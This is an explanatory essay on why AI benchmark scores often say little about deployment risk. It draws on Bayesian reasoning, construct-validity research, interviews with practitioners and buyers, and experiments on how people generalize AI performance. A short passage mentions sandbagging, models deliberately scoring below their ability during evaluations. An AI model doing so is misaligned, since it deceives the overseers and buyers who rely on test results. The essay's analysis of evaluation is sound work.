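# How evaluators and buyers read AI benchmark scores that say little about deployment risk

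## What a benchmark score can say about deployment risk

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. GSM8K, a well-known example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model's score is the percentage of its answers that exactly match the reference answers. Developers publish scores like this when they release a model, and the people who read them include those deciding whether to buy it or let the public use it.

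Benchmarks began as an aid to buyers. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) trace them to 1962, when the Auerbach Corporation's reports compared vendors' computers on prototype tasks so that customers did not have to weigh every feature. By 1976 the US government was using mock programs to compare computers for its own procurement. A customer who needed a machine for file management could look at a test of file management. Buyers of language models are worse off, because they should also know whether a model will do harm, and most published scores measure something else.

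### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Deployment risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from a model in a particular setting, with its users, tools and limits. Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) work on its software. Capability is what the agent can do, such as find and fix a bug. Propensity is what it tends to do, such as stay in the folder it was told to work in. A safeguard is a measure that limits harm, such as a sandbox that cuts the agent off from the internet. A capability score, such as a coding benchmark result, measures how well the model performs tasks, but not whether the agent stays in its folder or whether the sandbox works.

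*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. The propensities it mentions include risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Propensities need a different mathematical model from skills. In the standard model of a capability test, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability exceeds the difficulty of the task, so more ability is always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends that model to propensities by giving each task a suitable range, so that an agent can have too much of a trait as well as too little. For example, an agent with too little caution might delete the wrong database, while one with too much might ask permission so often that it never finishes the task. The paper also reports that capabilities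 and propensities together predicted performance better than capabilities alone.

Capability and disposition are harder to separate in an actual test, so a low capability score doesn't always prove that the capability is missing. A system with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate may do badly at persuasion tasks, and its low score would reflect disposition as much as a lack of skill. Experimenters have also found models performing below their real ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

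### When a score is irrelevant to a risk

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a belief. In terms of odds (the chance that something is so, divided by the chance that it is not) it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(score | risk is high) / P(score | risk is low)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often a model would get this score with the dangerous fault and without it. When the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing, so the score is irrelevant to that risk. Discounting a score means giving it only the weight its ratio warrants, which may be none.

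In an invented example, a hospital wants a model to help its doctors with prescriptions. It estimates a 10% chance that the model has a serious fault, which is going along with a doctor's mistaken dose instead of flagging it. The developer then announces a high score in competition mathematics. Suppose that 60% of models with the fault reach that score, and so do 60% of models without it. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the fault, and 60 of those reach the score. Of the 900 without the fault, 540 reach it. Among the 600 high scorers, 60 have the fault, which is still 10%, so the score gives the hospital no reason to change its estimate.

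An impressed reader supposes instead that only 20% of faulty models could do so well, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 27, and the estimated probability of a fault drops from 10% to about 3.6%, although the danger to patients hasn't changed. If a table listed five irrelevant scores and the reader treated each as independent evidence with a ratio of 1/3, the estimate would fall below 0.05%.

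In practice, the ratio is rarely exactly 1. A high score may come from a wealthy developer that also tests more thoroughly for safety, which would put the ratio somewhat below 1. But a buyer who can find out about the safety testing directly should use that information, and the mathematics score then adds little.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment that produced something close to the hospital's problem. Researchers retrained language models to sound kinder, and their instructions for rewriting replies in a warmer tone required every fact to stay the same. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts, according to the *International AI Safety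 Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Those benchmarks therefore had a ratio near 1 for telling a warm model from its more reliable counterpart. The researchers created the fault on purpose, so the experiment shows that errors can multiply while scores barely change, but not how often this happens in ordinary products.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is weaker evidence than it seems that benchmark scores are irrelevant to deployment risk, because we would need to compare these models with low-scoring ones, which may well have given such answers more often.

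A benchmark score that is little help in judging one risk can matter a great deal for another. A high coding score, for example, is little help in judging whether an agent will respect its instructions. A better programmer might understand the instructions better but might also be better at getting round them, and it's hard to know in advance which effect is larger. The same score should lower the estimated risk that the agent will wreck a database through incompetence, and raise the estimated risk that criminals will use the model to break into other people's systems. Bengio and colleagues make the general point about cybersecurity, where the capabilities that help defenders may also speed up attacks. How far the estimate of misuse should rise depends on the safeguards and on who gets access.

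A reader can err by treating a score as evidence of safety when it isn't, or by ignoring a score that does bear on the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding score is three times as likely from a model that could seriously help an attacker as from one that couldn't. A reader who had put the chance that the model could seriously help an attacker at 10% should then raise it to 25%, but one who dismisses all benchmarks will stay at 10%. Developers rely on ratios of this kind when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to adding safeguards.

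### Direction and readiness

People who defend benchmarks and people who attack them often have different uses in mind. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate*, an essay from a Stanford laboratory, distinguishes two uses. A score works as a compass if it shows that a model is better at the task than its previous version or than another model. Using the score as a certificate means treating it as evidence that a model is ready for some use, which requires the score's absolute level to be meaningful. Scriven drew a similar distinction in program evaluation in 1967, between formative evaluation, which helps a team improve something while building it, and summative evaluation, which judges whether the finished thing works.

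A team that misreads a benchmark score during development usually wastes one of its own training cycles. When a misleading score gets a model approved for deployment, the harm falls on users who had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts the score can run a pilot first, but a regulator often can't. Developers will also optimize for whatever threshold the regulator writes into a rule.

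Koyejo draws on image recognition for evidence that the direction of a benchmark result can hold even when its level does not. Researchers had spent nearly a decade improving their models against the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 images, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, from a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the named object. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%.

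The order of the models hardly changed. The model that had ranked first came third, the one that had ranked fourth came first, and AlexNet, an early deep-learning system, stayed in 64th place. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the familiar images, later models should have gained less and less on new ones.

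The level of accuracy depended on how the images were chosen, which few readers of a score would think to ask about. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, favouring images that a larger share of the workers had picked. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original test on one and 2.1 points above it on the other, compared with a drop of 11.8 points on the main version. All the photographs had correct labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later argued that the standard way of matching a new test to an old one introduces a statistical bias. After they measured the workers' choices again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction leaves less of the drop to blame on the models, but 83% is still not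 a fixed property of a model, because the score changed with the choice of images.

Koyejo claims only that the retest proves a stable ranking is possible. It tested the benchmark in one way, with a new and harder sample of the same task. The ranking may change if test questions leak into the training data, if the best models all score near the top of the scale, or if some developers train harder than others for the kind of task on the test. Recht and colleagues add that they cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount. The retest also ranked models only by their skill at recognising objects, so a buyer who wants to know which model will do less harm needs a separate reason to think that more skilled models do less harm.

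### Construct validity and the claim to be general

A test's construct is what its makers mean to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which they succeed. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe validity as how well a score serves as evidence for claims about the phenomenon. Where validity is low, they write, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". One of their examples is the AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on AIME questions would not predict how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

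Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Benchmarks of alignment, meaning roughly whether a model acts as people intend, often tried to measure concepts with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because agreement between two reviewers of the same article was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Offering evidence of validity also does not necessarily establish it. I still expect that weak validation is common, and the figures give no reason to doubt it.

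A benchmark can have construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure, and still be irrelevant to a given deployment risk. A mathematics benchmark can measure mathematics perfectly but have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the risk that worries the hospital, in which case its scores are no evidence about that risk. A benchmark with "safety" in its name can lack construct validity and mostly measure general ability. Presenting gains on such a benchmark as gains in safety is called safetywashing.

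Raji and colleagues object to benchmarks that claim to measure something general, such as "language understanding". Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The rooms turn out to be arbitrary (one is for carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They find the same arbitrariness in GLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers long treated as a general marker of progress. Its makers collected about 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. A GLUE score measures performance only on the eight or nine tasks that remained, all of them in English.

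The same accuracy can also carry different risks on different tasks. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that anyone sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones would want 99% or more. A score averaged over many such tasks hides these differences in risk.

Koyejo treats this paper by Raji and colleagues as the canonical statement of the view that benchmarks are broken, and replies that such critics attack benchmarks as a certificate while researchers defend them as a compass. The reply is only partly fair, because Raji and colleagues say outright that they do not deny the usefulness of benchmarks. They want benchmarks tied to concrete, well-defined tasks, and they recommend other methods for broader questions, such as audits and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Their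 argument also applies to benchmarks as a compass. If no finite set of tasks can represent general ability, a rising GLUE score is evidence of progress on GLUE, and further evidence is needed to show progress towards general understanding.

Raji and colleagues see the worst distortion in marketing, where sellers offer a benchmark result as a sign of how a product will perform in use. In January 2021, Microsoft presented a model's better-than-human result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as a milestone toward general AI. Baidu had earlier cheated on ImageNet to inflate claims about its products. The researchers also warn that a good average score can hide poor performance on minority groups and help a seller justify deployment, as had already happened with commercial facial recognition.

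## What practitioners and buyers say they do with scores

Developers feature benchmark scores prominently in their marketing, but the people who choose models may not believe the scores. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports on video interviews held in September 2024 with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or had decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Most were researchers or engineers, but the group also included a nurse and a venture capitalist. Koyejo, who cites these interviews to support the distinction between a compass and a certificate, co-wrote the paper.

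Starting without a hypothesis, the researchers pulled 521 passages, mostly single sentences, from the transcripts, labelled each one by topic and looked for patterns among the labels. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory and use it where little theory exists yet. It is a good way to find out what reasons people give, but 19 interviews can't establish how common each reason is.

All the participants used benchmarks to compare models, for instance to check whether a new version was better than the last. In academia a better score was a success in itself, and one research team lead said that nobody can publish a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark. But product and policy staff seldom treated a good score as enough to act on, because they had to decide whether a model was good enough to use, and a ranking doesn't show that. One engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark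 on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A firm can't tell from these scores whether to rely on the models now or wait for 95%, and the answer might change if people scored only 60% on the same questions.

Another engineer compared a score to body weight, which is worth tracking from week to week in one person but is a poor guide to which of two people is healthier. If he is right, scores are much more useful for comparing successive versions of one model than for comparing models from rival developers. Buyers usually compare rivals, so his analogy gives them reason to doubt even the relative comparisons that everyone in the study was comfortable making.

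Hardy and colleagues explain the continued use of benchmarks with a standard theory of why people adopt a technology. The theory considers whether people expect the technology to do its job, how easy it is to use, whether others expect them to use it, and whether they have the support they need. Benchmarks did well on every factor except the first. One doctoral student said that researchers run MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, because everyone else does. The happiest users worked on speech recognition, where the usual measure is roughly the share of words a system gets wrong, which is also what customers want to know.

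### Ruling out and approving

Product and policy staff gave scores some weight. Hardy and colleagues report that a low score can stop a model from being deployed, though a high score doesn't guarantee deployment. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. A scientist on a product team described late nights when scores fell shortly before a release and his colleagues had to find the mistake or switch to another version of the model. Yet he got "very nervous" when people called a model launchable because of its benchmark score.

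It makes sense to reject a model for a low score but not to approve one for a high score. A company that needs contracts translated can reject any model that fails a good translation test, whatever its other merits, but a model that passes might still leak the contracts. This reasoning only works if the test measures something the job requires. A competition mathematics score, for example, is no reason to reject or approve a model for writing letters. Ruling out weak models also does nothing to prevent misuse, since the models that remain are the ones that would be most useful to a criminal.

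The interviews support the asymmetry less firmly than the summary suggests. The engineer who spoke of a hammer blow worked in research and was describing the end of a project, not a blocked release. The late nights ended with a repaired model. A software developer on the product side said he had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, which is evidence against the use of scores to rule models out as well as to approve them.

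The researchers' tally of labels shows the same pattern. They labeled ten passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, fourteen as describing some influence on a decision, and two as describing no influence. Only three passages were about whether to use a model for a particular purpose. These are counts of passages, so one participant could account for several. Still, benchmarks evidently influenced many decisions, and few of those recorded were about deployment.

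### When safety is at stake

Participants whose work involved safety were the most demanding. A policy researcher said that comparing models is feasible, but assessing how much risk a model poses is much harder because people will use it differently from how it is used in a benchmark. A doctoral student working on medical models had found that results on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over to the clinic. The scientist who got nervous about launches took "safe" to mean compliant with his company's policy, which no public benchmark tested.

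These participants made their own tests. The policy researcher had experts in the relevant field write the marking scheme, revise it and see how the grades changed. The product scientist wanted test users and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He also avoided reporting a single number, because a gain on one measure often came with a loss on another. This annoyed the developers, who wanted one number to improve.

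This is the study's best evidence that people discount scores. When these people couldn't answer their question with a score, they looked for other evidence. But they also built evaluations, so they knew the weaknesses of benchmarks better than an ordinary buyer would, and they had some interest in saying that the existing ones weren't good enough.

The sample leans in the same direction. Hardy and colleagues approached recognized experts, posted invitations on LinkedIn and X, and asked participants to suggest others, which tends to bring in people who think alike. They did not watch participants choose a model, and they warn that interviewees may say what makes them look competent. AI specialists look competent when they call benchmarks flawed, so I expect the interviews to understate how much scores count.

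The participants' main complaint was about the gap between a test and the work people do with a model, so it matters less that developers have since replaced the models that were on sale in September 2024. People interviewed later made the same complaint.

### Shortlists and recommendations

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed another 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. They built products such as legal search tools and a system that writes up medical conversations, mostly on top of models that other companies had trained. None reported running a broad benchmark suite such as MMLU to evaluate a finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for his purposes. But several teams had used benchmarks and leaderboards (public rankings of models by score) to narrow down the options when they first chose a model.

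After that they relied mainly on people. Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, and fifteen worked with experts in the field. Twelve began with what they called vibe checks, trying the system informally to see whether the answers felt right. A vibe check tests the actual product, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a medical assistant gives a dangerous answer once in every 500 replies. Someone who tries 50 representative prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 1,500 prompts for a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once. A team that distrusts benchmarks and relies on its own impressions instead may therefore have replaced one weak source of evidence about harm with another.

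Teams that had stopped using public benchmarks sometimes returned to simple numbers when they had to persuade colleagues. A data scientist working on content moderation reported an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules with the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged. She chose it because it gave people one number to follow, even if they didn't know what an F1 score was. Her colleagues could see whether the score had gone up, but they couldn't tell from it whether the system was missing threats or deleting harmless posts.

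*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) also describes people using leaderboards to make a shortlist. The researchers interviewed eight computer scientists (five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers), recruited through the University of Waterloo and by referral. Seven of the eight knew that companies can tune their models to do well on a fixed benchmark. One brought up Meta. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, differed substantially from the model it released to the public. The paper reports that all eight distrusted leaderboards but went on using them as "weak priors", meaning rough starting points that limit the search.

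"All eight" is hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts. Five participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and one reported never checking a ranking. The paper lists only three as using leaderboards to filter models. The interviewer showed each participant examples of different kinds of leaderboard before asking for opinions, so some of the distrust (and the unanimous preference for sites like Chatbot Arena) may have been a first impression. One researcher, who regularly used leaderboards himself, did all the interviewing and labelling, although he sent each participant a summary of their interview to correct.

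The few researchers who used rankings could do so consistently while distrusting them. A flawed ranking can still be slightly more likely to favour a model that suits the task than one that doesn't, which gives it a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. Discounting it would mean treating it as a weak prior. The interviews can't show whether these researchers gave rankings so little weight.

Scores can also reach people indirectly. Seven of the eight said they chose models mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one put the share at 90%. The people advising them may have been reading the leaderboards. Suppose a researcher thinks a new model is as likely as not to be better for her work, and that a good ranking should double those odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Four colleagues then recommend the model, all because of the same good ranking, which she hasn't seen. If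 she treats their advice as four independent pieces of evidence and doubles the odds for each, she will reach 16 to 1, or 94%.

When companies use scores to make a shortlist, the scores can decide which model they choose without changing anyone's beliefs about harm. Suppose a company has ten models to choose from and thoroughly tests the three with the highest mathematics scores. If mathematics is irrelevant to the harm the company fears, there is only a 3 in 10 chance that the safest model is among those three. The company may be right to say that it gave the scores no weight in judging safety, and it may pick the safest of the three, but it never tested the other seven. A company can't test everything, so it needs some way to shorten the list, but a measure of the skill it is buying would serve it better than a general ranking.

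### Buyers who cannot interpret the numbers

The people in these studies knew more about AI than most buyers do. The City of Amsterdam interviewed 18 of its own staff, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how they select language models. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka et al., 2026) reports that the staff struggled to connect a benchmark score with what a model would do for them. Even technical employees were unfamiliar with well-known tests such as MMLU. They also said raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model and overlook others that might do the job as well and fit the city's values better.

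These employees were predicting their own behaviour, and the account of the interviews is brief and gives no counts. I still find their prediction more convincing than a claim to be unmoved by scores, because they admitted they would follow a number they didn't understand, which people who want to look competent would be inclined to deny.

The city responded by building a public comparison of more than 30 models. It uses ratings from one to five instead of raw scores, and also covers social bias, energy use and cost. An advisory board of city experts had said it was acceptable for a model to fail to answer a question as long as it was honest about its limits, so the city measured honesty separately from factual accuracy. Models that did well on accuracy didn't necessarily do well on honesty, so a department that chose the model with the highest accuracy score could end up with one that makes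 up answers instead of saying it can't answer.

*Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* suggests that many British buyers don't get as far as looking at benchmark scores. The technology trade association techUK published it in May 2026, after a half-day workshop in March whose participants included AI vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers. They reported that buyers rarely ask for model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, largely because most procurement staff don't know how to interpret them. They also found vendors' disclosures inadequate and said that buyers lack the leverage or knowledge to demand better ones. Sometimes customers don't get to choose a model because a supplier switches on AI features in a product they already have, without their knowledge.

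The workshop collected impressions, and techUK gives no figures for how many buyers ask for what. The claim about model cards is still plausible because it reflects badly on both the vendors and the buyers who attended. Buyers who never open a model card won't be swayed by its mathematics score, but they will also miss any safety tests and warnings in it. Discounting the scores would require them to read the card, set aside the irrelevant figures and use the rest.

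Buyers sometimes have no performance figures to use. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 forms that vendors had filled in for a coalition of US state and local governments. On 21 of them, the vendor gave no results when asked how well the product performs, and 18 of those 21 named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Others made claims like 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None reported a result on a public dataset, so agencies couldn't compare products. Agencies often relied instead on certifications of a vendor's general practices, such as ISO standards, which don't cover the model's behaviour. Public benchmarks may have been missing because these vendors were selling finished products rather than models.

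Independent surveys of how companies choose models are scarce. Futurum, an analyst firm, surveyed 876 decision-makers, but it asked how they choose an AI vendor rather than a model. Experience with AI came first, at 52%, followed by data handling and privacy at 51% and price at 45%. A company could choose a vendor on these criteria and still use a leaderboard to choose among that vendor's models.

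### Whether scepticism amounts to discounting

Someone who is sceptical of benchmarks in general can still misjudge a particular score. Most complaints in these interviews are general: companies game the tests, the questions are bad, and the numbers don't match real work. A buyer who concludes that all benchmarks are marketing will ignore the irrelevant scores, but will also ignore a coding score that should raise the estimated risk of misuse.

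The interviews therefore give only weak evidence that buyers discount irrelevant scores. The safety specialists in the 2024 study probably do, at least in their own fields, since they built other tests. The Amsterdam staff expected to be drawn to the highest scorer, even though they struggled to see what the numbers meant for their own work. The interviews recorded everyone else's attitudes but did not measure how much a score influenced them.

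To test whether people discount an irrelevant score, researchers would have to ask them how likely a model is to cause a particular harm, with and without showing them the score. If the answers differ, people haven't discounted the score, whatever they say about benchmarks. Laboratory experiments on how people generalize from one task to another come closer to this test than any interview can.

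## Experiments on whether people carry performance over to unrelated tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how an AI's performance on one task changes what people expect of it on the next. The researchers recruited 240 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan a day trip and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it got 30% right in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% with the pictures. They randomized the order of the three tasks and didn't tell participants how accurate the assistant would be.

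Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 in total. In each round, participants either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer beside the correct one. Before each task and after every round, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right. These ratings record participants' beliefs before and after they see the evidence, which interviews can't do.

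Biswas and colleagues tested for spillover, where performance on one task changes beliefs about an unrelated one. As they had expected, participants' last confidence rating in one task predicted their first rating in the next. A participant who finished a task 10 points more confident in the AI than someone else began the next task about 3 points more confident (coefficient 0.296, standard error 0.043). In a simpler regression, the difference was 4.3 points.

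Some of those 3 points may come from participants' general opinion of AI. A person who thinks well of AI will give high ratings in every task, whatever happened in the previous one. Participants who said beforehand that they tend to trust automation started about 8 points higher for each step on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared each participant's ratings only with that participant's other ratings, the 3 points shrank to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They report this only in an appendix.

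The within-person figure is probably too low, because each participant moved between tasks only twice. Someone who happens to give high ratings at the start of her second task will tend to give high ratings at the end of it too. Her final ratings then seem to rise from the first task to the second and her starting ratings to fall from the second to the third, which lowers the estimate.

The random order of the tasks gives better evidence, because people who had just finished the picture task should have been no more trusting by nature than people who had just finished the grammar task. Each extra 10 points of actual accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting rating by 0.9 points, so an increase from 30% to 90% accuracy raised it by about 5 points. Spillover therefore seems to be real but modest. It also had little effect on what people did, since the paper's estimates imply that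 a rating 5 points higher would raise the share of questions a person let the AI answer from 50% to about 52%.

### Slow correction

Feedback in the new task should have corrected a poor starting guess. To work out how far it should have moved each person, Biswas and colleagues asked her in advance what she would believe after one more right answer and after one more wrong one. Suppose she starts at 60% and says that a right answer would take her to 64%. She is treating her 60% as if it rested on nine earlier answers, because one more correct answer turns 5.4 out of 9 into 6.4 out of 10. Bayes' rule then determines how far each later answer should move her:

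step = (outcome − current expectation) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n₀ is the number of earlier answers her initial view counts as (nine here), and t is the number of answers she has now seen in this task.

Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. The main estimate was 52% of the required change, and looser criteria for excluding inconsistent replies gave 47% to 49%. The woman in the example would go from 60% to about 62% instead of 64%. The required change depends on people's predictions about themselves, so they may have fallen short partly because they overestimated how much one answer would sway them.

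The same people can learn too much from an unrelated task and too little from the one in front of them, because spillover affects where they start and slow learning keeps them near that starting point. Suppose two people begin the grammar task 6 points apart because the AI impressed them differently with the pictures, and each gives their first view as much weight as ten answers. After ten rounds of the same feedback, they would be 3 points apart if they followed Bayes' rule, but 4.5 points apart if they moved only half as far as they should.

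Buyers often see the evidence in a similar order, reading the launch announcement before running their own tests. A buyer impressed by a mathematics score may therefore need more bad test results than she should before she changes her mind. This is an extrapolation, since participants in this experiment judged only whether answers would be correct and learned about the AI from experience instead of a published score.

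### One intelligence or several abilities

Biswas and colleagues think people form a single overall impression of an AI, and an earlier experiment supports this. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds then saw the true scores.

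Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, and other people to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback reduced the AI's expected advantage but didn't remove it. After all 16 sets, participants with high-scoring partners still rated the AI about 0.6 questions above the human, although the researchers had matched the AI's and the human's scores.

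Even with feedback, participants expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's. Those with a low-scoring AI partner lowered their estimates in every topic after the first round, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating it on average. They did notice some of its strengths and weaknesses, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one with a single ability.

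The participants' expectations were wrong for this AI but may not be wrong for AI in general. Kelly and colleagues chose a language model separately for each topic to match the AI's scores to those of real people. The AI could therefore be several models presented as one, with a pattern of strengths copied from humans. A single model's abilities might well have been more closely correlated across topics.

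People generalize from only some of what they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked Prolific users how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the latter a set of tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

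In a pilot with random pairs of questions, users usually left their estimates unchanged. This is consistent with discounting, although a single answer is weak evidence even about a related question. The researchers wanted to study cases where people do generalize, so they trained a small language model to find pairs likely to change users' estimates. They collected most of their 18,972 examples this way, so the full dataset overstates how often people generalize, and the pilot is a better guide.

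Someone who sees two questions side by side can easily tell that a television sitcom has nothing to do with arithmetic. Participants in the 2026 experiment had ten rounds to form a general impression, and nobody asked them to consider whether one task was relevant to another. A benchmark score has something in common with both situations. It is impressive because it summarizes many answers, but it usually comes with the name of a subject, so readers can ask whether that subject matters.

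Users could also be wrong about which questions were related. After seeing Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answer a question about Hume's theory of morality, some became more confident that it could tell which of two short stories described something clearly wrong, but it couldn't. This is about as close as the study comes to safety, but the story question tests a skill, and a model that can recognize a wrong act in a story might still help someone commit it.

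Vafa and colleagues also calculated what would happen if people used a model only when they were confident enough in it. They compared the actual answers of eight language models with people's beliefs, as predicted by a separate model they had trained. With a confidence threshold of 50%, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 99%, which suits a job where trusting a wrong answer is very harmful, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest at 0.392.

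The researchers conclude that capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the 0.013 gap is small and rests on predicted beliefs, so it is weak evidence that buyers would be better off with the smaller model. The individual failures are more convincing. In one, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football puzzle, then failed a nearly identical puzzle that users had expected it to solve.

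### A mathematics score beside a poor safety result

Buyers usually read about benchmark scores instead of watching a model work, so older research on numbers in product descriptions is also relevant. *Specification Seeking* (Hsee, Yang and colleagues, 2009) reports five studies of how specifications, such as a camera's megapixels, affect what people choose. Specifications influenced people who could try the products, even when they considered the specifications uninformative. In one study, participants produced the specifications themselves from their own experience of the products, so they could not learn anything new from the numbers (*We've got your number*, University of Chicago press release, 2008).

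The best-known of these experiments offered a choice between two cameras, one that took sharper pictures and one that took more vivid ones. According to PCR's *The bigger the number, the more think it is the best* (2008), the participants were students at a Chinese university, and the two sample pictures were one photograph that the researchers had edited in two ways. Time's *Swaying Shoppers* reports that 26% of those who saw only the samples chose the sharper camera, compared with 75% of those who were also told that the sharper camera had 4 megapixels and the other had 2. Participants had been told they would never print a photograph larger than the samples, so the extra resolution had no obvious use beyond what they could already see.

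A third group saw the resolution given as the number of dots along the picture's diagonal, and 51% of them chose the sharper camera. A camera with twice as many pixels has only about 1.4 times as many dots on the diagonal, so the same advantage looked smaller. The choice of measure can also change how large a difference in benchmark performance looks. A model that gets 98% of questions right seems barely better than one that gets 96%, but it makes half as many errors.

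The dilution effect is the tendency to make less use of informative details about a person when uninformative ones accompany them. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley presented evidence for it in 1981. If you learn that a job applicant has twice missed important deadlines, and also that he has brown hair and grew up near a lake, the missed deadlines should worry you less than they would alone. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, calls such judgments regressive, meaning that they move back towards the average.

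Dilution also occurs when people judge products. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* describes an experiment in which participants judged a product from favourable or unfavourable information. Either kind affected their judgment less when it came with irrelevant information.

Suppose the hospital from the first section is choosing a model, and it puts the chance that the model will go along with a doctor's mistaken dose at 10%. The model then does badly on a test of this fault, a result six times as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one. The odds of the fault rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a 40% chance. A high mathematics score that is irrelevant to the fault should leave the estimate at 40%.

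Dilution predicts that the estimate will fall back towards 10%, because the irrelevant score weakens the effect of the safety result. Specification seeking predicts that the high mathematics score will make the hospital more inclined to choose the model. This might happen even if the hospital still believes the risk is 40%, because Hsee and colleagues studied preferences, not estimates of danger. Here both effects favour the model, but their predictions differ when either result changes. The table gives the predicted effect of adding a mathematics score, compared with showing the safety result alone.

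| Safety result | Mathematics score | Specification seeking | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | High | More attractive | More attractive |
| Poor | Low | Less attractive | More attractive |
| Good | High | More attractive | Less attractive |
| Good | Low | Less attractive | Less attractive |

A high mathematics score shown beside a poor safety result could make buyers less cautious either because they treat mathematics as a sign of quality or because the extra number dilutes the safety result. To tell these effects apart, an experiment would also need to show some buyers a low mathematics score. The low score would make buyers more cautious if they treat it as a sign of quality, but less cautious if it dilutes the safety result.

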